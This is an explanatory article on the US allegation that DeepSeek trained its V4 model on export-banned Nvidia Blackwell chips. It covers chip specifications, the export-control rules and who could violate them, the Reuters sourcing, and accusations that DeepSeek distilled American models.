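# The US allegation that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips

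## DeepSeek, Nvidia's Blackwell chips and what training a model involves

DeepSeek is a Chinese company, based in Hangzhou, that develops large language models (the kind of software behind chatbots) and publishes them for anyone to download. In February 2026, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official alleged that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which are sold by the US company Nvidia and barred from China under US export rules. Most observers take the model to be DeepSeek-V4, which came out two months later. The official declined to say how the government knew. Later information comes from press reports, company disclosures, court cases and the model itself. Assessing it requires some understanding of what "training" a model covers and how Blackwell chips differ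 from others.

### DeepSeek up to early 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer Capital Management, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded in 2015 to trade using machine learning. By mid-2022 the fund had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced on the market, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had that many. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, backed by this computing power.

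The company drew little attention abroad until it released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, on January 20, 2025. V3 outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open model of the time. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, while comparable models usually cost tens to hundreds of millions, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The figure covered less than many headlines suggested. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek multiplied the chip hours of the official training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. The total also excluded salaries and the cost of data.

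Investors nevertheless began to doubt how many chips the industry would need. By January 27 DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a single day. (The share price later mostly recovered.)

People in Washington worried that China could catch up despite the export controls. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had adapted this chip from its H100 to meet the first US limits, and could lawfully sell it in China for about a year, until October 2023. Some commentators concluded that the controls had failed. CSIS attributed the episode to that early gap in the rules and argued that the controls still hurt, citing Liang's remark in July 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. Nvidia was also criticized. In January 2026 John Moolenaar,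 the Republican chair of the House China committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support in getting more out of its H800s, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

Suspicion about DeepSeek's hardware predates the Blackwell allegation. In early 2025 the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, reported that DeepSeek and its parent had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including at least 10,000 H100s, which could not legally be sold to China. CSIS noted that DeepSeek would have had reason to conceal such chips, but also that V3's design fits the H800 closely. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, explains that the H800's links to neighboring chips run at 400 gigabytes a second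 instead of the H100's 900, so the engineers built V3 to limit traffic between machines. This makes it credible that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but it doesn't show what other chips the company owned.

### Training, running and publishing a model

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a comparatively short program uses to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. V3 has 671 billion weights. Before training starts, the developer sets the weights to random values, a step called initialization. The computer then feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the tokens that come next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, on many chips at once.

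Most of the computing happens in pretraining, where the model learns from a very large body of text (14.8 trillion tokens for V3). Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. For V3, pretraining took about 96 percent of the chip hours and post-training less than 1 percent; the rest went on teaching the model to handle longer texts. A lab can run these stages on different machines, so the statement that DeepSeek trained a model "on Blackwell" could refer to the whole process or to one part of it.

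V3 took relatively little computation to train, largely because of its design, known as a mixture of experts. The model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so only 37 billion of its weights are used for any one prediction. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token, roughly a tenth of the 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights every time. The drawback is that a lot of data has to travel between the experts, which sit on different chips.

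Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed. Using the model to produce answers is called running it, or inference, and can be done on different hardware from the training. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800s, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that Huawei engineers then ran it on Huawei's own Ascend chips. An announcement that a DeepSeek model works on Huawei hardware therefore doesn't show which chips it was trained on.

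DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. Users have downloaded them more than 75 million times from one open-source platform, according to a Reuters story carried by Virginia Business. Anyone with the files can run the model on their own machines, alter it, or examine the weights. The files do not include the training data or a log of the machines used in training, so outsiders who want to know about the hardware must rely on what the company discloses or look for traces in the weights.

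The US official also alleged that the new model likely relied on distillation of American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs or judgments of another. In the simplest form, a developer trains a newer model on a strong model's answers. In the form Reuters described, the established model grades the newer model's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning. The dispute is over distilling other companies' models. In January 2025 OpenAI said that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models, and CSIS considered the evidence fairly strong, partly because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. Proof of such distillation would not show whether DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, because a lab can distill a rival's model on any chip.

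### The chips

An AI chip, or GPU, combines silicon that does arithmetic with fast memory that holds the numbers it works on. Nvidia's chips do this arithmetic in dozens of processing units called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. The H100, H200 and H800 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The next generation, Blackwell, joins two large pieces of computing silicon in one package where Hopper has one. Rubin has since followed Blackwell, but at the time of the allegation Reuters still described Blackwell as Nvidia's most advanced chip. Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative.

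The table gives peak speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format DeepSeek used for most of V3's heavy calculation. One petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second. Nvidia's published figures for this format apply to data with a special pattern of zeros, which doubles the rate. The Blackwell speeds here are therefore half the published figure for a system, divided by the number of chips in it.

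| Chip | Maker and generation | Peak 8-bit speed per chip | Memory per chip | Typical system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Nvidia, Hopper (version for China) | about 2 petaFLOPS | 80 GB | eight-chip server |
| H200 | Nvidia, Hopper | about 2 petaFLOPS | 141 GB | eight-chip server |
| B200 / B300 | Nvidia, Blackwell | 4.5 petaFLOPS | about 180 GB / 288 GB | eight-chip server |
| GB200 / GB300 | Nvidia, Blackwell | 5 petaFLOPS | about 186 GB / 288 GB | 72-chip rack |
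| Ascend 910C | Huawei, 2025 flagship | no native 8-bit floating point; about 0.75 petaFLOPS at 16 bits | 128 GB | up to 384 linked chips |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei, 2026 series | 1 petaFLOPS | 128 GB (950PR) / 144 GB (950DT) | up to 8,192 linked chips (950DT) |

The H200 and H800 compute at the same speed because both are based on the H100. The H200 uses the same computing silicon as the H100, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, but has more and better memory. The H800 is an H100 with slower links. Its high-precision arithmetic is also weaker, but that matters little for AI.

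According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It adds that the gap is probably wider in practice, because Nvidia's software is more mature and uses more of its chips' capacity. In his keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's Eric Xu (2025) presented the 950PR, available from early 2026, as a chip for recommendation systems and for the first stage of answering a query. The version meant for training, the 950DT, was not due until the fourth quarter of 2026, months after V4 came out.

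B200s and GB200s contain much the same silicon but come in different machines. In a B200 server, eight chips share one board. By Nvidia's figures, each chip can exchange data with the other seven at 1.8 terabytes a second, while the server's external connection totals 0.8 terabytes a second for all eight combined. Larger jobs need many such servers, and data moving between them must use the slower connection.

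The GB200 NVL72 extends the fast links to a whole rack. It holds 72 Blackwell chips and 36 of Nvidia's Grace processors, which handle general computing. Nvidia describes the 72 Blackwell chips as acting like a single giant chip. The rack has 18 trays of processors and nine trays of switches that connect them, according to Nvidia's developer site. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* reported that it needs liquid cooling, weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kilowatts. An eight-chip B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts and fits into a conventional rack, according to a data sheet from the reseller DALCO. The GB300 rack has the same layout as the GB200 NVL72, with newer chips and more memory.

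### Why a lab would want the newer chip

A GB200 is rated to do 8-bit calculations two and a half times as fast as an H800. If both chips spent the same share of their time on useful work, a training run that would take 2,000 H800s 60 days could be done by 800 GB200s in the same time, or by 2,000 GB200s in 24 days. Nvidia advertises a larger gain for training, four times the speed of the H100, but this is its own projection for clusters of about 32,000 chips. A lab would also save time or chips on the many experiments it carries out before the final run. CSIS put the number of these in the hundreds for V3.

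Blackwell's gain in energy efficiency is harder to determine. Nvidia claims 25 times more performance than the H100 for the same electricity, but that figure comes from a test of running models and shouldn't be applied to training. Even a smaller gain matters when a data center has a fixed power supply, because the same building can then do more computing.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the links between chips can matter as much as the chips' speed. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could run in an idealized case where communication between chips limits the speed. Over the network connections they had, sending data to the experts and collecting the results takes about 121 microseconds. This happens twice in each of the model's 61 layers, which adds up to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens a second for each user. With the links of a GB200 rack, the same step takes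 6.7 microseconds and the maximum rises to about 1,200 tokens a second. They stressed that the second figure was theoretical and untested. The calculation is for running a model, but it is also relevant to training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate very large numbers of answers.

The same paper describes several limits of the hardware DeepSeek's engineers had. During training, up to 20 of the SMs in each H800 moved data instead of calculating. Hopper also loses some precision when it adds up 8-bit results, and the engineers asked for hardware that could handle finely scaled low-precision numbers directly, naming Blackwell as an example. They had designed a network for as many as 16,384 chips but connected just over 2,000, "due to policy and regulatory constraints". These limits give DeepSeek a clear motive for obtaining Blackwell chips, but any other lab working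 on Hopper in 2025 had much the same motive, so it is weak evidence that DeepSeek obtained them.

### Timeline

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek had smuggled chips into China to train its next model. In the same week, according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*, President Trump authorized sales of the older H200 to approved Chinese customers. The senior official made the Blackwell allegation to Reuters on February 23, 2026. DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, in a large version, V4-Pro, and a small one, V4-Flash. On November 12, 2026, Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' study *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The study matched traces in V3's weights to Hopper chips, those in V4-Flash's to the B200 or B300, and those in V4-Pro's to the GB200 or GB300.

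## What US export rules barred, and what would count as a violation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, sets performance thresholds for AI chips rather than singling out Blackwell by name. Anyone who wants to send a chip above those thresholds to China needs an export license. For most such chips, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means it normally refuses the license. Blackwell chips are "banned" in China in this sense. The rules mainly govern shipments and restrict how a chip is used only in limited ways, so whether anyone broke them in training V4 depends on where the chips were, who owned them and how they got there.

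### How the thresholds work

AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the US control list. BIS published the text that applied during most of V4's development in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Its main measure is "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts that as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the chip's data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Including it puts different number formats on one scale, so a chip that is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 has the same TPP in both. If the formats give different TPPs, the highest one counts. The doubled speeds that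 manufacturers advertise for certain data don't count.

A data-center chip falls into the most restricted class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. BIS gives the example of a chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its "performance density", the TPP divided by the area of its logic silicon in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets this second test if its logic silicon measures about 270 square millimeters or less. Without the second test, a manufacturer could sell several small chips to do the work of one large one.

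The table applies the formula to the 8-bit speeds given earlier. The last column refers to a limit BIS introduced in January 2026 for chips it would consider licensing.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold | Under the 21,000 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | about 2,000 | about 16,000 | 3.3 | yes |
| H200 | about 2,000 | about 16,000 | 3.3 | yes |
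| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 7.5 | no |
| GB200 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 8.3 | no |

None of these is a borderline case, not even the H800.

### How the line moved

The original October 2022 rule also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so the H800's slower links kept it outside the controls. A year later, BIS rewrote entry 3A090 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and slow links no longer exempted a chip. The change stopped further sales, but it didn't make it unlawful to keep using H800s already in China.

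In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close allies. Companies were to comply from May 15, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officers to ignore it. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, in *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), advised clients that the older restrictions on China still applied, including the presumption of denial.

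President Trump then began to bargain over access to the Chinese market. His administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to meet the US limits, in April 2025. It allowed them again in July and then announced that it would take 15 percent of the revenue, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). In August, Trump also signaled that he might allow sales of a scaled-down Blackwell, but he later reversed course and suggested that Nvidia should keep its most advanced chips for American companies, according to Reuters.

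Neither statement about Blackwell changed the regulations. A B200 would have to lose about 87 percent of its speed to fall below a TPP of 4,800. A half-speed version would have a TPP of 18,000, slightly more than an H200's, and would still have needed a license. Trump's suggestion could have taken effect only if BIS had started granting licenses or rewritten its rules.

That is what happened with the H200. On December 8, 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25 percent share for the government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra (2026). BIS carried out the decision in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller still needs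 a license, and has to meet a long list of conditions:

- The sale must not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- The total computing power of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received.
- The chips must not go to military or intelligence users, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

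Another condition bars buyers who rent out the chips from sharing the weights of models trained on those chips with anyone the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. This would be a problem for a lab like DeepSeek, which publishes its weights.

The rule does not mention the 25 percent. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), noted that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips in the same performance range. Chips made abroad must enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the tariff is probably how the government collects its share.

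The new policy kept the presumption of denial for Blackwell chips such as the B200, which is far over the 21,000 limit. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out that the easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so the presumption also remained for H200s already abroad. The policy also came late for V4, which DeepSeek released just over three months after the rule took effect.

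### Who can break the rules, and what they have to know

The license requirement covers exports, which send a chip out of the United States; re-exports, which send it from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which change its user or use within a foreign country. The chip remains under US jurisdiction after it leaves the United States, so a company in Singapore that has never dealt with an American can break US law by sending a server containing it to China without a license.

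Some of the rules apply only to people with "knowledge". According to Kirkland & Ellis, the regulations define this to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is the case, so deliberately not asking is no defense. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warned companies not to "self-blind" to avoid needing a license.

General Prohibition 10 of the US export rules makes it unlawful to buy, store, use, finance or service an item while knowing that someone has violated the rules in connection with it. A company that knowingly trains a model on smuggled chips can therefore violate the rules even if it had no part in the smuggling. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips could also breach General Prohibition 10, because it presumes that Huawei had them made in violation of US controls. Under this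 reading, DeepSeek would also risk a violation by training on those chips.

The table shows how the rules applied to Blackwell chips up to April 2026, assuming that nobody had a license.

| Case | Original seller | Middleman | Chinese user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller ships chips to China | Violation, even without knowledge | Violation if it knew | Violation if it knew |
| Non-Chinese buyer abroad sends chips on to China | Violation only if it knew of the plan | Violation, even without knowledge | Violation if it knew |
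| Chinese company's subsidiary buys chips and keeps them abroad | Violation, but lawyers differ on whether it must have known who the buyer was | Same as the seller, if it resells to the subsidiary | Violation if it knew |
| Chinese company rents chips from a non-Chinese data center abroad | None in ordinary commercial cases | None in ordinary commercial cases | None in ordinary commercial cases |

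### Chips that reached China

A company that ships Blackwell chips to China without a license breaks the rules even if it didn't mean to. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) that the section of the regulations now covering these chips imposes strict liability, so BIS can penalize an exporter without showing what the exporter knew. A criminal case is harder to bring because the Export Control Reform Act reserves criminal penalties for willful violations.

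Diversion is less straightforward because it starts with a sale that BIS would have allowed. Suppose a server maker sells Blackwell servers to a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner. While V4 was in development, BIS was not enforcing any license requirement for that sale, though an unenforced worldwide requirement formally remained in the rules until November 2026. If the Malaysian company then sends the servers to China, it has made an unlicensed re-export. The server maker has not broken the rules unless it knew, in the broad sense, that this would happen.

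In May 2025, BIS published 11 new warning signs of diversion, which Kirkland & Ellis summarize. Among them are that a customer began ordering advanced chips only after the October 2022 controls, has little online presence, or wants servers delivered to a residential address. A seller who ignores several of these signs could find it hard to argue later that it suspected nothing.

The Chinese company at the end of the chain would also have a weak claim of ignorance. BIS's policy of refusing licenses for such chips was public, and a company buying thousands of them would expect to see paperwork. US courts mostly can't reach a company in Hangzhou, but BIS can put it on the Entity List, which bars others from sending it controlled US goods without a license. The May 2025 policy statement warned that foreign companies could be added to the list for training models that might support Chinese military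 intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if they had broken no rule.

### Chips that a Chinese company's subsidiary bought abroad

Since November 17, 2023, BIS has required a license to supply these chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. This covers, for example, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, even if the chips never leave Malaysia.

In January 2025, BIS moved the 2023 requirement, as it applied to the most powerful chips, into the section of the regulations that contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. In May it said that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so companies could reasonably wonder whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS stated only after the allegation, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the requirement had been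 in force all along.

Trump administration officials, however, worried that subsidiaries had meanwhile bought Blackwell servers legally (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). The written record mostly supports BIS. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis told clients within weeks of the May 2025 announcement that sales to Chinese-headquartered companies still needed a license. In its H200 rule of January 2026, BIS also stated that it was keeping the presumption of denial for those companies' operations abroad. An unlicensed sale after that date would be hard to call lawful, but for earlier sales, a seller could at least argue that BIS had created the confusion. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, likewise concluded in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) that the earlier requirement had survived but that companies might have violated it inadvertently.

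Lawyers also disagree about what the seller must have known. The 2023 version applied only if the seller knew that the chips were going to a Chinese-headquartered company. Hogan Lovells thinks the requirement lost this condition when BIS moved it, so strict liability now applies. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) describes the May 2025 announcement as, in effect, a return to the 2023 version, which would restore the condition. The disagreement hardly matters if the subsidiary carries its parent's name. But if the subsidiary hides its ownership behind a shell company, a seller who didn't know about the Chinese parent would be liable only under Hogan Lovells' reading.

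### Chips abroad that a Chinese company used remotely

A Chinese lab can also train a model remotely, on chips that someone else owns and keeps in another country. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the export regulations. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that until November 2026, US controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to users in countries where the chips could not be sent without a license. In AFP's *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*, investor Stephen Wu gave the example of chips in Johor, Malaysia, that operate "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

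The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted some of this, but BIS never enforced it. BIS instead issued the May 2025 policy statement, which applies to people who sell chips to a data center that will train models for Chinese companies, and to Americans who help with the training. But they need a license only if they know that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, not if they know only that the customer is Chinese and wants to train a large model.

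V4 is a general-purpose model, so it would not meet this test without evidence of such a use and of who knew about it. If DeepSeek rented Blackwell chips from an independent data center in Southeast Asia that had obtained them properly, probably nobody broke the rules. There is some dispute about this too. When BIS restricted remote access, it also made claims about the legality of earlier arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls those claims "contestable".

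### The case that the official's account implies

The official told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. If so, lawful remote access to chips abroad cannot explain DeepSeek's use of them. Somebody would have exported or re-exported them to China without a license, unless BIS had secretly approved the shipment. Secret approval is very unlikely, because the official also said the United States was not shipping Blackwells to China.

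The official did not say how DeepSeek got the chips. They could have come straight from a seller or through a chain of middlemen, or a subsidiary could have bought them abroad and moved them later. In each case the shipment into China was a violation, and DeepSeek also committed one if it used the chips knowing how they had arrived. The legal charge therefore depends on both the location and the type of chip. If the official was right that DeepSeek trained on Blackwell but wrong about Inner Mongolia, the training might have been legal.

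## The official's statement to Reuters and the replies from China and Nvidia

Reuters published the allegation on the evening of Monday, February 23, 2026. It attributed every claim about how DeepSeek trained the model to one "senior Trump administration official" and cited no document or second witness. Within days, Reuters published more from the same official in a second story, about which chipmakers had received early access to DeepSeek's next model, and this time it named the model as V4. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried the second story.

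### The claims about the chips

In Reuters' wording, the official sounds surer of some claims than of others. Reuters quoted the official directly only on policy: "we're not shipping Blackwells to China." It paraphrased the rest, so small differences in phrasing may come from the reporters.

| Claim | How firmly Reuters put it | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained its new model on Blackwell chips | As a fact | Traces in the published weights, company disclosures, purchase records |
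| The chips are at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia | "Likely"; the second story gave "mainland China" without a qualifier | Shipping records or a witness, but not the weights |
| DeepSeek will remove technical indicators of American chips | The US "believes" it will; in the second story, it "may seek to" | Examining the released files, though a successful removal would leave nothing to find |
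| The model relied on distillation of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | "Likely" | Those companies' records of who used their models |
| DeepSeek will say that it used Huawei's chips | As DeepSeek's plan (second story only) | DeepSeek's own statements at the release |

The official's firmest claim was that DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwell chips, but it left unclear how much of the training used them. Reuters first wrote that the model was "trained on" Blackwell, but later in the article referred to "the model they helped train", which could also describe a run done mostly on other chips. Reuters did not report how many chips were used, when they were used, or which type of Blackwell they were. The claim would be true if DeepSeek used a few hundred B200s for post-training or several thousand GB200s for pretraining, but the second case would be a far more serious failure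 of the export controls.

Reuters also wrote that the model could come out "as soon as next week", but V4 came out two months later. The article does not attribute the date to the official, and AI companies often miss release dates, so the delay is only weak evidence against the other claims.

The legal charge depends heavily on the chips' location, which the official was less certain about. Reuters did not always convey that uncertainty. The last sentence of its final version refers to the chips' use in "DeepSeek's Inner Mongolia-based facility", without the word "likely".

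Neither story explains what the "technical indicators" were. They could have included software written for Nvidia chips, or a hardware description in DeepSeek's technical paper. Signs of American chips alone would not have proved a violation, because DeepSeek had H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell when it made them. Washington had also let Nvidia resume sales of the weaker H20, although Reuters could not establish whether DeepSeek had approval to buy any. Only a sign that distinguishes Blackwell from Nvidia's older chips would support the allegation. Researchers reported such "fingerprints" in Chinese models in November, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), so outsiders could test the central claim.

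At the time, however, the prediction made the allegation harder to refute. If nobody had found traces of Blackwell in V4, the official could have replied that DeepSeek had removed them. The claim about Huawei similarly cast doubt in advance on anything DeepSeek might say about Chinese hardware. DeepSeek could also truthfully say it had used Huawei chips without contradicting the official, since a lab can use different chips for different stages.

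The second Reuters story gave some reason to expect DeepSeek to promote Huawei. Two unnamed sources said that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks' head start to adapt their software to V4, but had not given access to Nvidia or its American competitor AMD. Such preparation concerns running V4, not training it. Developers usually share a major model with the leading chipmakers before release, and DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers. Reuters could not determine why DeepSeek had changed its practice. Ben Bajarin, head of the research firm Creative Strategies, thought the move was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to disadvantage American hardware in China.

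### The distillation charge

Two of the four American companies named in the official's claim about distillation had already accused DeepSeek publicly, so the claim needed no secret intelligence. OpenAI made its accusation on February 12, in a memo to the House committee on China. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo's Reuters report on the memo, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees "developing methods to circumvent OpenAI's access restrictions", partly by using third-party services that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), DeepSeek was using the material to train the successor to R1, which would connect the alleged distillation to the model the official was talking about.

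Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on February 23. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) is time-stamped 1 p.m. in Washington, some hours before the Reuters report. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. The accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic said it had traced them to particular DeepSeek researchers.

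Some of those requests closely fit Reuters' description of distillation. They asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and a lab can use those grades as the reward signal in reinforcement learning. Others asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produced worked examples for training a new model. A third group asked for inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thought these were probably meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from censored topics.

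Anthropic's account is much more detailed than the official's, but it describes the evidence without reproducing the logs and does not identify the DeepSeek model that benefited. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, or about 1 percent of the total, compared with over 13 million for MiniMax. Even at 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges would come to 1.5 billion tokens, or about 0.01 percent of the text used to pretrain V3. That amount could not have replaced pretraining, which takes nearly all the computing, but it could still matter in post-training, where developers use far less data and its quality counts for more.

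There is less evidence about Google and xAI. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to the House China committee from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, cites complaints by both companies about Chinese firms in general. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says some developers suspected DeepSeek of copying Google's Gemini for a 2025 update to R1. The official may have known more, but the public evidence for the charge is strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic.

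Commentators disagreed about how much distillation reduces a lab's need for advanced chips. FDD described it as a way around the export controls, since a lab that learns from a stronger model needs less hardware of its own. Anthropic argued that large-scale distillation "requires access to advanced chips", and that this strengthened the case for controls. Both could be partly right, because copied answers save a lab some experiments, but the lab still has to train on them.

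Nobody knows how much distillation contributed to the quality of Chinese models. Mahmood conceded that the effect was hard to estimate, but argued that the steady gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models was what one would expect from copying. A shortage of chips or learning from published research could also produce a steady gap.

It was also unclear how much of the alleged distillation was illegitimate. Anthropic complained that DeepSeek had broken its terms of service and its ban on customers in China, but it did not object to distillation itself. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the accusations in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

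On April 23, the day before V4 came out, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing "foreign entities, principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the memo, as quoted by Asia Times, models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In an Associated Press story carried by Michigan Public, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, warned that companies would struggle to separate unauthorized distillation from legitimate requests, comparing it to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

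People on both sides of the debate over selling chips to China supported this charge. David Sacks, who favored the sales as White House AI adviser, had said in early 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, traces the suspicion to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service for developers.

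### What the official would not say

The official declined to tell Reuters how the government knew about the chips, how DeepSeek had obtained them, or how the news would affect the decision on whether DeepSeek could buy H200s.

The refusal to explain how the government knew does the most to weaken the statement as evidence. An informant who had seen the machines would be much stronger evidence than a satellite photograph of a large building. The official might also have relied partly on the press. In December 2025, The Information reported, from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). If the official's knowledge came from that article or from the same people, the two reports amount to one piece of evidence. Governments have good reason to protect their sources, so the refusal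 is not a sign that the evidence was poor, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge it.

The official refused to say how DeepSeek got the chips, which could mean that the government was protecting an investigation or that it did not know.

The third refusal concerned a decision that was still open. The Trump administration had approved H200 sales in principle, but disagreement over the conditions was holding up shipments. If the administration believed DeepSeek had broken the rules on a large scale, it would have had an obvious reason to refuse the company a license, but the official did not say it would do so.

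### What "confirmation" meant

Reuters' final version describes the statement as "U.S. government confirmation of DeepSeek obtaining the chips", but earlier versions do not use the word "confirmation". The text carried by the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, refers instead to "the news, not previously reported". A somewhat later version, in Arab News, keeps that phrase and adds an outside expert. The final version also adds a paragraph crediting The Information with the earlier smuggling report.

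The official's claims are the same in all three, so the new wording probably reflects a correction about who had the story first rather than stronger evidence. "Confirmation" here means that an anonymous senior official supported what another outlet had already reported. It does not mean that the government published a finding or that Reuters independently verified the claim.

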